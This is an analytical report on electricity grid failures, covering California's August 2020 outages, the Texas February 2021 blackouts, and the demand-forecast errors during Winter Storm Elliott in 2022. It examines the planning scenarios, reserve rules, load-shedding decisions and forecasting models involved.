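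Operators held back the emergency demand response until 5 p.m. because its contracts limit how often and for how long they can use it. They then called for about 800 MW and got 476 MW in the first hour. By 6:30 p.m. they had used all the demand response, every available plant was running, and solar output was falling fast.

CAISO was still meeting its load when it began cutting off customers, but it had run short of spinning reserve, the spare capacity on plants that are already running and can respond automatically. The rules let it count customers it could disconnect towards its slower reserves but not towards spinning reserve. If the Diablo Canyon nuclear station or a major import line had then failed, uncontrolled outages might have spread to other western states. CAISO cut off nearly half a million customers to protect against a second failure, which never came. That was the right use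 of the rule given what operators knew.

On Saturday, storm clouds reduced solar output by more than 1,900 MW between 2 and 3 p.m., so operators called on almost 900 MW of emergency demand response two hours earlier than on Friday. Wind output then fell by 1,200 MW in the hour to 6:12 p.m. One minute later, the Panoche gas plant dropped from 394 to 146 MW. The plant was working properly, but the company that handled its schedule had sent it a mistaken instruction. CAISO learned this only afterwards. Operators saw a loss of 248 MW at the worst time of day, and at 6:28 p.m. they ordered a 500 MW power cut. They cancelled it at 6:48 p.m., after wind output had recovered by more than 500 MW.

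Operators could, in principle, have cut exports instead. The agencies argue that this would have been dangerous at short notice. Operators would have needed to know each export's priority immediately, and the receiving grids had no warning and might have fallen into emergencies too. Cancelling an export can also mean having to cancel an import on the same line. These are good reasons not to cut exports at 6:30 in the evening, but they apply less to the day before, when a working reliability check would have rejected the exports and given everyone time to adjust.

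Public conservation was a larger untapped resource. CAISO asked people to save electricity on the 14th, but it had no paid advertising for these appeals, and the Twitter account for them had 8,000 followers. Holden (2021), who chaired the state Assembly's energy committee, complained that the outages came with "little to no public warning".

Officials responded very differently the following week. CAISO forecast peaks of 49,824 MW for Monday the 17th and 50,485 MW for Tuesday the 18th, both above its once-in-ten-years level. The governor declared an emergency, and officials put conservation appeals on motorway signs, phoned factories and had 22 Navy and Marine Corps ships switch to their own generators. CAISO also suspended convergence bidding from the 18th and warned exporters that it might cut off their exports. Actual load was 4,655 MW below forecast on Monday and 3,365 MW below on Tuesday,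 and there were no rotating outages. The agencies give conservation most of the credit for the lower load, which is plausible, but they measured the reduction against extreme-heat load forecasts that may have been too high.

### Heat or planning

Critics thought officials were using the weather as an excuse. Sioshansi (2021), in *California's Outages Blamed On Warming Climate*, responded to the agencies' preliminary report by arguing that heat had contributed but the "duck curve" was decisive. This curve, named for its shape, shows net load staying low at midday and rising steeply in the evening. Grid planners can anticipate that rise every sunny day. In Clean Coalition's *What CAISO Didn't Tell You About the August Blackouts* (2021), Loretta Lynch, a former president of the utilities commission, blamed poorly regulated electricity markets.

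The agencies' final report still listed the heat wave first among three causes, followed by planning and market practices, and identified no single root cause. In the covering letter, the agencies accepted shared responsibility for outages that Californians had "unnecessarily endured". In a press release from CAISO (2021) and the two commissions, Marybel Batjer, head of the utilities commission, linked climate and planning, saying that faster warming called for faster improvements in planning.

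The critics are more convincing than the agencies about the two days when people lost power. On the 15th, load was almost exactly what planners had assumed and the margin was sufficient at the peak, so extreme demand can hardly be the main explanation. The agencies nearly concede this by writing that the outages might not have happened without some of the planning and market problems. Their weather explanation is stronger for 17 to 19 August, because they doubt that the existing margin would have been enough on those days without emergency measures.

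### The fixes and the heat wave of 2022

CAISO first corrected the reliability check, starting with the market for 5 September 2020, in time for another heat wave that weekend. From then on, only exports that passed the corrected check would get firm priority. The market monitor found that exports fell significantly and that the change helped CAISO get through the weekend without cuts, although heavy conservation also helped.

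Changes to planning took longer. The utilities commission told the three largest utilities to look for more capacity for summer 2021 and asked for proposals to reduce demand in the hours when solar output is low. CAISO recommended applying the capacity requirement to peak net load as well as peak total load from June to October. It also began telling retailers when they had scheduled too little, and planned drills for utilities after some smaller ones failed to act on Friday's order.

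CAISO's grid faced a harder test in September 2022, when a ten-day heat wave took Sacramento to a record 116°F (47°C). Wood Mackenzie's *CAISO endures another heat wave by the skin of its teeth* reports that demand also set a record and the tightest hours again came in the evening, but CAISO avoided rolling blackouts. According to Utility Dive, CAISO's review found that its market systems had largely worked as designed and that neighbouring regions had plenty of power to sell at the worst moments. Because more outside power was available than in 2020, the 2022 heat wave is an imperfect test of the new planning rules.

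The review found another software fault in how the market accepted or cut low-priority exports when demand was very high. T&D World's *California ISO Posts Analysis of September Heat Wave* reported that CAISO installed a correction on 13 October, after the heat had passed. A separate test of whether each western grid has enough supply of its own before it draws on the others was too lenient. CAISO failed the test in two 15-minute intervals but should have failed it in six. These errors remained after two years of repairs and ordinary operation, in the parts of the software that matter most during a shortage.

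## Texas, February 2021: a worst case that was too mild

ERCOT planned for winter more carefully than California had planned for August. In November 2020 it published several scenarios for the coming season, including one that combined very high load with many plant failures. ERCOT calculated that the Texas grid would still have 1,352 MW to spare in that case. At 9 a.m. on 16 February 2021, the grid was 28,345 MW short.

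King, Rhodes and colleagues calculated that shortfall in a University of Texas report, *The Timeline and Events of the February 2021 Texas Electric Grid Blackouts* (2021). The state's utility commission, which oversees ERCOT, paid for part of the study and gave two of the researchers access to confidential data, but the team kept control of the content. The table compares ERCOT's scenarios with the report's figures. Thermal plants are mainly gas, coal and nuclear. The load for 16 February is ERCOT's estimate of what customers would have used without power cuts. FERC and NERC date the same peak to 15 February.

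| MW | Ordinary winter peak | Low wind | Extreme load and outages | 16 February, 9 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak load | 57,699 | 57,699 | 67,208 | 76,819 |
| Thermal plants out of service | 8,616 | 8,616 | 13,953 | About 31,200 |
| Wind output | 7,070 | 1,791 | 7,070 | About 4,240 |
| Reserves | 16,198 | 10,919 | 1,352 | −28,345 |

The grid was about 29,700 MW worse off than in the extreme scenario. Thermal plant outages account for about 17,260 MW of that difference, load for 9,610 MW and wind for 2,830 MW. FERC and NERC found that an average of 34,000 MW was out of service from the morning of 15 February to the afternoon of the 17th. Their figure includes wind and solar farms, so it isn't directly comparable with the scenario's 13,953 MW, but it was nearly half of the highest winter load ERCOT had ever served.

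ERCOT considered low wind only alongside ordinary load and ordinary outages. Subtracting the same 5,279 MW loss of wind from its extreme scenario would have shown a shortage of 3,927 MW. Even this combined scenario would have been far too mild. During the three days of power cuts, wind farms averaged 3,100 MW and at one point produced about 500 MW. But a planner who saw that shortage in November would have had to ask which customers to cut off, and for how long.

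### The winters behind the scenarios

For its ordinary scenario, ERCOT averaged weekday-morning outages from the three previous winters, starting with 2017–18. Those winters included the cold spell of January 2018, when Texas set its previous record for winter load, but ERCOT did not need to shed load then. For the extreme scenario, it used what it described as the 95th percentile of expected outages, which could only be as severe as the data behind it.

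ERCOT's extreme scenario for 2021 was milder than the freeze its grid had already experienced in February 2011. At the lowest point of that freeze, breakdowns took out 14,702 MW in Texas, and scheduled maintenance took out another 12,413 MW. The total of about 27,000 MW was nearly twice the outages in the 2021 scenario. The comparison is rough, since the 2011 figures count plants at their full rated capacity and owners built and closed many plants over the next ten years.

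The extreme load figure had a similar weakness, as it was only about 1,500 MW above the January 2018 record. FERC and NERC explain that southern operators based their 50/50 and 90/10 forecasts on the same years, most of them mild, with few days cold enough to cause the steep rise in electric heating. They suggest basing extreme forecasts on severe winters alone.

The weather had precedents. FERC and NERC compared five cold spells and found that 1983 was colder than 2021 on several days in Dallas and Houston, and that 1989 was still Houston's coldest winter on record. The storm was much less out-of-distribution for a planner who looked back forty years than for one who looked back three.

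### The advice from 2011

After the 2011 freeze, federal and regional investigators urged plant owners to insulate and heat exposed pipes, put up wind breaks and find out what temperatures their plants could withstand. They told grid operators to ask plant owners before a storm how much power each plant could produce, given the cold and possible gas shortages. They also asked utilities to review which gas facilities needed protection from power cuts. After later cold spells, officials recommended testing how the grid would cope with losing different amounts of gas-fired generation and planning for more extreme conditions.

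This advice was voluntary, and many owners ignored it. In Texas and MISO's southern region, over 40 percent of the owners and operators whom FERC and NERC questioned said they had not adopted specific recommendations from the 2011 report or from NERC's winter guideline. Twenty-six Texas units had no winter plan. A 2011 Texas law required the utility commission to report on whether power plants were ready for extreme weather. The commission filed one report, in 2012, and King and colleagues could not determine whether it followed up with the plants.

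Money may explain some of this. When plants froze in 1989, regulated utilities owned them and could recover the cost of winter protection through customers' bills. By 2011, generators were competing in a wholesale market, with no assurance of recovering that cost. Most wind-farm owners in Texas, for example, didn't buy the cold-weather packages available for their turbines.

ERCOT and staff from the regional reliability body typically inspected 75 to 80 units a year, though they did so remotely in 2020 because of the pandemic. Inspectors could check whether a plant was following its winter plan, but found it hard to judge the plan itself unless the plant had frozen before. Losses from frozen instruments had fallen in the cold spells after 2011, which must have looked like progress. But in February 2021, freezing caused at least one unit to fail or lose output at about 82 percent of the companies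 that had declared themselves ready for winter.

King and colleagues counted 585 Texas units with problems in 2021. Of these, 96 had also had problems in 2011, and eight had failed or lost output in 1989 as well.

### Good load forecasts, bad outage assumptions

ERCOT's short-term load forecasts were much more accurate than its winter scenarios. For the peak of 15 February, its forecast was 9 percent too low five days ahead, 4.1 percent three days ahead and 0.05 percent the day before. The last figure probably overstates the forecast's accuracy, because FERC and NERC could compare the forecast only with ERCOT's own later estimate of load without power cuts.

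The errors were larger for individual hours. On 8 February, ERCOT forecast 58,728 MW for 8 a.m. on the 15th, almost 17,000 MW below its later estimate. On the morning of the 14th, the forecast for that hour was still 3,540 MW (about 5 percent) too low. King and colleagues attribute at least part of the error to the weather forecasts ERCOT used. For north-central Texas, the predicted low for the week fell from 20.5°F (−6.4°C) in the forecast of 8 February to 0.5°F (−17.5°C) in the forecast of the 12th.

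By the weekend, ERCOT knew roughly how much electricity Texans would want, but it had no comparable forecast of plant failures. Instead, it relied on operating plans that generators' representatives filed and were supposed to update as conditions changed. FERC and NERC later recommended that plant owners estimate how much of each unit's capacity grid operators could count on in the forecast cold, so that mass failures would not surprise them. The 2011 investigators had recommended much the same thing.

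Even a forecast built from the plants' stated temperature limits would have been too optimistic. Across Texas and the neighbouring regions, 81 percent of freezing-related failures occurred at temperatures above the unit's stated limit. Those limits often didn't account for freezing rain or for wind, which strips heat from exposed equipment, and many owners didn't know their units' limits.

Small frozen parts caused many of the outages. Many power stations measure pressure and water level through thin, water-filled pipes called sensing lines. When the water freezes, the instrument sends a false reading, and the control system may shut down a plant that is otherwise working. One Texas coal unit stopped while producing 577 MW because frozen sensing lines falsely indicated too much water in its steam drum.

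Some plants of every major type failed. Between noon on the 14th and noon on the 15th, the gas capacity out of service rose from 12,000 to 25,000 MW and coal from 1,500 to 4,500 MW, and Texas also lost 1,300 MW of nuclear capacity. Ice had stopped many wind turbines days earlier. After adjusting for wind speed, King and colleagues found that the output lost to wind-farm outages fell from 9,070 to 5,020 MW over the same 24 hours, so frozen turbines cannot explain why the grid nearly collapsed that night.

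### What ERCOT knew by Sunday evening

ERCOT's meteorologist began warning colleagues on 28 January that mid-February could bring temperatures like those of 2011. Daily emails then went to system operations staff, load forecasters, executives and others. From 8 February, ERCOT told generators to check their fuel and winter protection, and it cancelled 75 planned outages at 53 units. It also received notices that gas suppliers would restrict deliveries, including one on 10 February that power plants in parts of Texas would get no gas from the 12th.

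On Sunday the 14th, ERCOT had every available unit running, because a plant that stops in deep cold may not start again. At 9:21 a.m. it told the utility commission that it might have to declare an emergency that day. Load reached a record 69,871 MW in the hour to 8 p.m., and the plants met it. At 9:58 p.m., with load falling and reserves recovering, ERCOT cancelled its warning of a reserve shortage. Outages began to climb sharply at about the same time, and roughly 6,000 MW more went out of service over three hours.

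Cancelling the warning was reasonable for that evening, but forecast demand for Monday was almost 7,000 MW above the record ERCOT had barely met. ERCOT had no idle plants left to start. Its links to other grids could carry at most 1,220 MW, and SPP, its neighbour to the north, was heading into its own emergency. ERCOT would probably have had to cut off customers on Monday even if no more plants had failed. Operators could have managed that shortage in daylight, but the overnight failures left them struggling to keep the grid running at 2 a.m.

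### From midnight to two o'clock

Between 12:06 and 12:11 a.m., four units failed or reduced their output, removing 326 MW. That was small for a grid the size of Texas, but more losses followed. The reserves below are the fast-responding kind that ERCOT used to declare its emergency levels.

| Time (a.m.) | Frequency (Hz) | Recorded reserves (MW) | What operators did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | 59.958 | 2,269 | Declared EEA 1 and called for 847 MW of demand response |
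| 1:07 | 59.868 | 1,761 | Declared EEA 2 and prepared to disconnect large customers |
| 1:20 | 59.944 | 1,377 (at 1:18) | Declared EEA 3 and ordered 1,000 MW of load shedding |
| 1:45 | 59.820 | 1,267 | Ordered 1,000 MW more |
| 1:50 | 59.496 | 1,435 | Ordered 3,000 MW more |
| 1:55 | 59.306 | 1,403 | Ordered 3,500 MW more |
| 2:00 | 59.689 (at 1:57) | 1,556 (at 1:57) | Ordered 2,000 MW more, for a total of 10,500 MW |

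Operators disconnected large industrial customers at 1:11 as demand response, which helped return frequency to its normal range by 1:16. But these customers had also counted as reserves, because relays would have disconnected them automatically if frequency had dropped to 59.7 Hz. Disconnecting them cut those reserves from 907 to 391 MW, leaving less protection against the next failure.

The first load shedding seemed to work, and at 1:26 frequency was back at 60 Hz. Then more than 1,500 MW of generation failed between 1:35 and 1:44, and another 1,712 MW in the next five minutes. ERCOT's operators responded with larger orders, totaling 4,000 MW of cuts between 1:45 and 1:50, but local utilities needed time to carry them out. At 1:54, load was only about 1,100 MW lower than at 1:45. Operators had to decide on each new cut before they could see the effect of the last one.

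Frequency had meanwhile fallen below 59.4 Hz, which started the nine-minute timers on power stations' relays. It reached a low of about 59.30 Hz, close enough to the threshold for automatic load shedding that some relays cut off 276 MW. When frequency recovered, about half of the nine minutes remained.

The margin may have been thinner than that. Eight units with up to 1,800 MW, most of it coal-fired, reportedly stopped because of frequency problems before the timers had run out. King and colleagues explain that equipment inside some plants had responded to the changing frequency, which made boiler and exhaust pressures jump and triggered other safety systems. Several of the units that ERCOT would have needed to restart the grid after a total blackout had also failed or lost output during the storm.

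Operators may also have had misleading information about their reserves. ERCOT later found that some generators' representatives had been slow to update the figures for their units. At 1:49, when frequency had dropped to 59.504 Hz, recorded reserves were 1,549 MW, more than when load shedding began, but some of that capacity probably didn't exist.

The order at 1:45 was too small in hindsight, but frequency had been normal ten minutes earlier, and every extra megawatt meant cutting off more homes in freezing weather. FERC and NERC concluded that ERCOT had understood conditions in real time and responded promptly. Its orders support that conclusion, since operators more than tripled the cuts within ten minutes as the failures accelerated. By 2:30 the grid was stable enough for them to restore 1,500 MW, but plants kept failing through the day, and by 7 p.m. the cuts had reached 20,000 MW.

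### How power cuts reduced the gas supply

Texas gas wells bring up water along with the gas. In a hard freeze, ice blocks the pipes, and icy roads keep crews from reaching the wells. FERC and NERC report that the state's gas production fell 70 percent below its January average, while King and colleagues cite a federal estimate that it fell by almost half. Power plants were losing fuel supplies days before the load shedding started.

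The power cuts then made the shortage worse. When ERCOT ordered load shedding, utilities disconnected circuits that supplied electricity to gas wells, compressors and processing plants. Those facilities stopped, less gas reached the power stations, and the lost generation increased the need for power cuts.

Most of the gas production and processing facilities that investigators surveyed had no protection from load shedding. A gas company had to ask its utility for protected status, and the state's application form excluded "field services", which may have discouraged producers from applying. Local utilities chose which circuits to cut, and ERCOT had not expected its orders to affect the gas supply. King and colleagues also found 67 electricity meters in the power plants' fuel supply chain that belonged to customers enrolled in ERCOT's emergency demand response programme. When operators called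 on that programme at 12:15 a.m., they were asking some of the plants' fuel suppliers to cut their electricity use.

The 2011 freeze had already exposed this problem. During that freeze, power cuts and other interruptions to customers' electricity contributed to 29 percent of gas production outages in the Permian Basin of west Texas and 37 percent of those around Fort Worth.

The loop did not cause most of the 2021 crisis, though. FERC and NERC attribute 21.5 percent of the fall in gas production across the region to lost electricity, including outages from power lines brought down by the weather. The share was already 18 percent in the 24 hours ending at 9 a.m. on 15 February, when load shedding had been under way for less than eight hours. Of the gas-fired units that suffered fuel shortages, 60 percent had run into trouble before load shedding began. Nobody knows exactly how much load shedding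 reduced gas production, because storm damage and deliberate cuts happened at the same time and few utilities had recorded which circuits served gas facilities.

### Why the outages stopped rotating

Utilities normally rotate outages, cutting power to one group of circuits for a short time, then restoring it and moving on to the next. Texas utilities shed 1,710 MW this way in 1989. The 2021 cuts were more than ten times as large, and utilities had plans to rotate only much smaller amounts. ERCOT had also cancelled its load-shedding drills that winter because of the pandemic.

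Utilities couldn't rotate the cuts among all their circuits because they had to leave on those serving hospitals, police stations and other critical customers, and keep at least 25 percent of load on circuits with automatic relays. Suppose a utility has 100 equal circuits, of which 30 are critical and 25 others have relays. It can rotate the cuts among the remaining 45. If it must keep five off at a time, each goes without power for less than three hours a day. If it must keep 26 off, roughly the share of load that ERCOT cut at the worst point, each is off for about 14 hours a day. With 50 critical circuits, the utility would have only 25 left to cut, one fewer than it needed, so all 25 would stay off.

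This is why utilities turned to the relay circuits. King and colleagues estimate that utilities manually cut over 1,000 of them, and possibly more than 2,000. People on the remaining ordinary circuits could wait days for their turn to have power, while neighbours who shared a circuit with a hospital never lost it.

ERCOT ordered the last customers reconnected at 11:55 p.m. on 17 February, after more than 70 hours of load shedding, although some stayed without power because of ice damage or because crews had to reconnect them by hand. At least 210 people died, a figure FERC and NERC took from a news report of July 2021, when the toll had just risen again. People died of hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning and illnesses that the cold made worse. The dead included a mother and her seven-year-old daughter, both poisoned by carbon monoxide. Authorities told more than 14 million people to boil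 their water because pipes had burst and water pressure had dropped. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the cost to the Texas economy at between $80 billion and $130 billion.

### What a harsher scenario could have changed

Better winter protection would have helped most. FERC and NERC estimate that protecting instruments, sensing lines and turbine blades could have reduced the Texas capacity with freezing-related outages by 67 percent. That might not have prevented every power cut, because load was so high and gas so scarce. King and colleagues think fixing any one of the problems would probably have made the outages shorter and less severe.

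ERCOT couldn't have rebuilt the state's power stations between November and February, however bad its scenario looked. But if the scenario had included a shortage of 10,000 or 20,000 MW, officials could have used those three months to work out how utilities would rotate cuts of that size and which gas facilities had to keep their electricity. The Texas legislature addressed both questions in a June 2021 law that also required power plants to prepare for winter.

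Adding gas facilities to the list of customers not to cut off did not require a new law or much time. Oncor, a large Texas utility, had 35 on its list when the storm began and had added 168 more by the time it ended.

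## Winter Storm Elliott, December 2022: why demand forecasts were too low

During Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, many grid operators in the eastern United States underestimated both demand and plant failures. ERCOT, by contrast, had an accurate demand forecast by the day before its February 2021 crisis, but no comparable forecast of plant failures. Most of the eastern operators' demand forecasts were much too low even though the cold had been predicted. On 14 December the National Weather Service warned of a high risk of temperatures far below normal across most of the country east of the Rockies from the 22nd to the 25th, and by the 19th grid operators were tracking the storm.

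### Sixty-four forecasts

FERC and NERC checked the peak-load forecasts of eight balancing authorities for 23 and 24 December. Each authority had made four forecasts for each day, from four days ahead to one day ahead. Only eight of the 64 forecasts were too high. The mean absolute percentage error was about 11.25 percent for the 23rd and 8.51 percent for the 24th, compared with the usual target of about three percent.

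These averages include the early forecasts, so they look worse than day-ahead errors would. PJM, the largest of the eight, runs the grid for more than 65 million people in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. Its first forecast for December 23 was 14 percent below the actual peak, according to E&E News' *Why the U.S. needs a grid that's 'bigger than the weather'*, but its day-ahead forecast was 6.6 percent too low.

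Even the day-ahead errors at several large operators were about two to three times the usual target. The table's figures for TVA and PJM come from TVA's *Winter Storm Elliott After-Action Report* (2023) and PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023). The figures for Duke Energy's two utilities in the Carolinas come from the South Carolina Office of Regulatory Staff's *Inspection and Examination Report* (2023). S&P Global (2023) reported the rest. The PJM and Duke peaks include estimates of the electricity customers would have used without demand response or power cuts.

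| Operator | Day | Day-ahead forecast (MW) | Peak load (MW) | Too low by (% of peak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | 22 December | 67,775 | 73,658 | 8.0 |
| MISO | 23 December | 100,033 | 105,916 | 5.6 |
| TVA | 23 December | 31,163 | 33,425 | 6.8 |
| PJM | 23 December | 126,968 | 136,010 | 6.6 |
| PJM | 24 December | 121,723 | 131,113 | 7.2 |
| Duke | 24 December | 33,273 | 36,543 | 8.9 |

Travis Kavulla of the power producer NRG Energy told S&P Global that grid operators typically overestimate demand, because a high forecast leaves them with more plants ready to run. This makes it more surprising that 56 of 64 forecasts were too low.

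The 56 errors were not independent, though, because the eight operators faced the same storm with similar methods, and each forecast the same two peaks four times. Many operators also share a supplier, Itron, whose software forecasts about 65 percent of peak load across North America's nine large grid operators. The count is good evidence that the forecasts shared some weakness, but it is little help in estimating how often such large errors occur.

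PJM's daily peak forecast missed its three percent error target on only one day between 1 and 23 December. If that count includes the 23rd, the one miss was on the day of the storm. Three weeks of good forecasts showed that the models worked in that month's ordinary weather, but not how much electricity people would use at temperatures that had not yet occurred. Alison Silverstein, a consultant who had worked for FERC and the Texas utility commission, told S&P Global that judging forecasts by their average error was "wholly inappropriate" because the size of the misses is what matters.

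### Three years of data

PJM's short-term models, like most of the others, used three years of load data, which for PJM ran from mid-2019 to mid-2022. That period included none of PJM's ten highest winter peaks, which are listed in a workshop presentation published by ESIG (2023), an association of grid engineers. The most recent of them was on 31 January 2019, a few months before the period began.

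One operator faced a night three standard deviations colder than normal. If December temperatures followed a bell curve, a night at least that cold would come about once in 740 December nights, or once in 24 Decembers. Real cold nights cluster and don't follow the curve exactly, but a three-year sample would still be likely to contain none.

Planners had allowed for winter loads about as high as those during Elliott. PJM's peak on the 23rd was just below its ten highest winter peaks and roughly matched its 50/50 forecast for the season. TVA's peak lay between its 50/50 and 90/10 forecasts. Duke had served higher winter peaks within the previous ten years, though never so early in the season. But the short-term models failed to predict such loads on these two days, even with a severe cold forecast as input. The storm was unprecedented mainly in relation to the models' three-year window and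 the time of year.

A longer training window would have included more cold weather, but forecasters have a good reason to keep it short, because customers' habits and equipment change. PJM mentions rooftop solar panels, data centres and new kinds of appliances, all of which alter how load responds to temperature. Fifteen years of data would include several severe freezes, but a model fitted to that data would also average in the habits and equipment of 2008. Forecasters could instead estimate the shape of the cold-weather response from old freezes and the general level of demand from recent weeks, although this assumes that the shape has not changed.

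Similar-day models, which start from the load on past days with comparable weather and dates, can also return a poor match when no good one exists. A MISO spokesman told S&P Global that no December day in MISO's historical data came close to the temperatures expected on the 23rd. A model could match the cold with a freezing January weekday, when schools and offices are open, or match the holiday with a mild Christmas Eve, when people need far less heating. Averaging the two would not reproduce the load of a freezing Christmas Eve. Unless forecasters scale the result up, it also cannot exceed the highest load among the days searched.

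PJM used several forecasting methods, including neural networks, similar-day searches and blends of several forecasts (PJM, 2023). Its training presentation treats holidays, drastic weather changes and extreme temperatures as separate conditions that suit different models, but on 23 December PJM had all of them at once. Blending reduces error when some forecasts are too high and others too low, but it helps much less when all the models are built from the same three years of data and miss in the same direction.

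### Why heating load steepens in deep cold

Load climbs faster in deep cold partly because heat pumps switch to resistance heating. FERC and NERC also describe an effect that depends on how fast the temperature falls. In ordinary cold, heaters switch on and off, so only some are running at any moment. For example, 1,000 homes with 10-kilowatt heaters that run half the time use about 5 MW in total. If the temperature plunges and nobody turns down the thermostat, the heaters may run continuously, raising the total to 10 MW.

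An invented example shows the effect on a forecast. Suppose load is 100 units at 50°F (10°C). It rises by 1 unit for each degree Fahrenheit of cooling down to 20°F (−7°C), then by 2 units for each degree below that. A forecaster with data only from above 20°F fits a straight line, which matches every observation, and extends it into colder weather.

| Temperature (°F) | Forecast from the line | True load | Error |
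|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 115 | 115 | None |
| 20 | 130 | 130 | None |
| 10 | 140 | 150 | 6.7% too low |
| 0 | 150 | 170 | 11.8% too low |

At 0°F (−18°C) the forecast is 20 units short, an error of about 12 percent. More data from above 20°F would not have helped this forecaster, because the line already fits those temperatures. The same data are consistent with load levelling off in deep cold, once every heater is running constantly. Itron's *A Perfect Storm of Uncertainty* describes this uncertainty before Elliott. At one weather station, the coldest temperature in the data before 23 December was about 12°F (−11°C), and forecasters could not tell whether load would flatten out below that or keep climbing, as it did. Itron sells forecasting software and has an interest in presenting the storm as unusually hard to predict, but its reasoning here is sound.

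Knowledge of heating equipment could have reduced the uncertainty that the data left. After the Texas crisis, FERC and NERC had advised operators to employ staff who understood how weather affects load, including through backup heating in heat pumps.

Electric heating probably contributed more in some regions than in others. PJM's staff looked at federal heating statistics and found no large shift to electric heating that would explain its low forecasts. But electric heaters already installed could have used more power in deep cold than a model would predict if its data included no such cold.

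New England's grid operator, by contrast, predicted its peak accurately, though it had more trouble in off-peak hours. A spokesman told S&P Global that the region depends less on electric heating and that temperatures there may have been closer to normal, which would have given the models more comparable data. Both explanations fit the evidence from elsewhere, but New England differed in both respects, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

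### A freeze over Christmas

On past winter holidays, PJM had forecast too much load more often than too little, so its staff had begun correcting those forecasts downward in recent years. They studied the models' errors on the same holiday in earlier years and adjusted for any repeated bias. This was reasonable, but both the corrections and the models were based on data from warmer Christmases.

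PJM's lowest load on 24 December 2022 was higher than its highest load on any Christmas Eve in the previous ten years. In the invented example above, reducing the forecast by four percent for the holiday would lower it from 150 to 144 at 0°F. If everyone stayed at home with the heating on and load was still 170, the forecast error would grow from 12 to 15 percent.

The timing of Christmas also made demand harder to forecast. It fell on a Sunday for the first time since 2016, so models with three to five years of data had no example of a Sunday Christmas. Some companies closed on the Friday, some on the Monday and some on both. Itron points out that even data from 2016 would have been of limited use, because far fewer people worked from home then.

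The front also moved unusually fast. Chattanooga, Tennessee, went from 49°F to 7°F (9°C to −14°C). In another presentation, PJM (2023) ranks 12-hour temperature drops since 2014 that ended below 15°F (−9°C). Elliott's was the largest at 29 degrees Fahrenheit, and the next largest was 22.

Such a sudden drop causes forecast errors because many models use the previous day's temperature as well as the current one. This normally improves the forecast, since buildings take time to cool. But Itron explains that after a sudden drop, the forecast depends too much on the earlier temperatures. Suppose a model gives today's temperature a weight of 70 percent and yesterday's 30 percent. If it is 5°F today and was 45°F yesterday, the model forecasts the load for 17°F.

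ERCOT's holiday error had a simpler cause. ERCOT (2023) reports that a new version of its forecasting software applied holidays differently, so its models subtracted the usual holiday fall in demand twice. The new version went live on 6 December, and Christmas was its first big holiday. Staff saw that the forecasts for the 23rd and 24th were "obviously too low" and switched to backup models from outside vendors. The backup models were less sophisticated and their forecasts were also too low, but they were more accurate than the models with the double subtraction. Itron, which supplied the software, told S&P Global that it was not at fault and that ERCOT had not had time to test the new features thoroughly. Texas had ample reserves this time, and no one lost power because of the mistake.

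### What the temperature error did not explain

Some of the error came from weather forecasts. In Texas, the front reached the major cities several hours early, and temperatures fell further than expected. SPP's peak forecasts were off by nine percent, and a spokeswoman said its models might have lowered load estimates because forecasters expected snow and ice that never came.

Several operators ran backcasts, using the actual temperatures in their load models, to see how much the weather forecasts had contributed to the error. FERC and NERC report that the load forecasts were still wrong, so temperature error cannot have been the whole cause.

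Error in the temperature forecast also appears to explain only part of Duke's underestimate. WUNC's *'We own what happened'* (2023) reported that Duke executives told North Carolina regulators the company's models had underestimated demand by 6 to 10 percent. But WRAL's *Was Duke Energy's forecasting accurate?* (2023) reported that the company's final temperature forecast for the morning of the 24th was within a degree or two of the actual low. A Duke vice president said that each degree of cooling in winter adds 200 to 300 MW of demand. At the higher rate, a two-degree error would account for 600 MW of the 3,270 MW shortfall in the table above, and it would take an error of about 11 degrees to account for all of it.

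Duke made that load forecast on the morning of the 23rd, perhaps with a less accurate temperature forecast than its final one. The temperature error is still unlikely to have been close to 11 degrees, because by that day the National Weather Service was predicting a low of 11°F (−12°C) for Raleigh, and the actual low was 10°F. The rate of 200 to 300 MW per degree may be too low for deep cold, but that would be an error in the load model rather than in the weather forecast.

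In a more ordinary season, a load model can be very accurate once it has the right weather. Cobb (*Forecast vs Actual Fall & Winter 23-24*, 2024) ran the actual weather from September 2023 to February 2024 through PJM's long-term load model and found a mean absolute percentage error of 1.78 percent for daily peaks. PJM used different, short-term models during Elliott, so the comparison is only rough.

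Wind makes buildings lose heat faster, and correcting a model for temperature does not account for this. SPP told S&P Global that it had too little past data on extreme wind chill to judge the effect on load. Duke was also looking into wind chill as a possible cause. Some of the error that remained after the backcasts may therefore have come from weather that the models represented badly, as well as from the holiday and the steeper rise in heating load.

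Demand growth was probably a smaller factor. A couple of operators told FERC and NERC that their areas had gained new load. In TVA's region, demand rose by nearly three percent between 2019 and 2022. Even if TVA's short-term models had missed all that growth, the growth would explain less than half of their 6.8 percent error on December 23.

### Adjusting the forecast by hand

Forecasters had several days to correct the models' forecasts themselves. On 22 December, PJM's staff raised their peak forecast for the next day from 124,600 to about 127,000 MW, which removed only about a fifth of the error.

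Their adjustment for the 24th increased the forecast error from about 7,100 to 9,400 MW. The preliminary forecast, also from the 22nd, was 124,000 MW. When the team revised it on the 23rd, load was running below that day's forecast. They concluded that the holiday was reducing demand and would continue to do so, and lowered the forecast to 121,723 MW.

Load may have been low that morning because the front was still moving across PJM's area and much of the cold had yet to arrive. PJM's staff instead interpreted the early figures based on past holidays, when the usual problem was over-forecasting. By evening, load was about 9,000 MW above the forecast.

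Two of the eight operators used adders to allow for error in their load forecasts. They were Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, and the jointly run Louisville Gas and Electric and Kentucky Utilities. FERC and NERC found that these two had the lowest mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) of the eight for 24 December.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. If the eight utilities had ranked in random order, those two would have come out on top about once in 28 times. But the investigators compared many practices after the event, and one of them was likely to match the results by chance. The two utilities also differed from the others in size, customers and exposure to the storm. When nearly every forecast is too low, almost any upward adjustment will improve it. The same adder would make the forecast worse on a day when the model was right or already too high.

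An adder also has to be the right size. To match the peak on the 24th, PJM would have needed to add 7.7 percent to its final forecast, and Duke 9.8 percent to the forecast it made on the morning of the 23rd. Adding three percent, the usual target for forecast error, would have left PJM more than 5,700 MW short.

An adder is useful because forecasters can apply it without knowing whether wind, heat pumps or holiday habits will cause the error. On 22 December, Duke's meteorologists wrote that they were concerned the load models would underestimate the effect of wind combined with cold. To act on that warning, forecasters had to decide how many megawatts to add, but Duke's past data contained no similar storm so early in the winter to base the number on.

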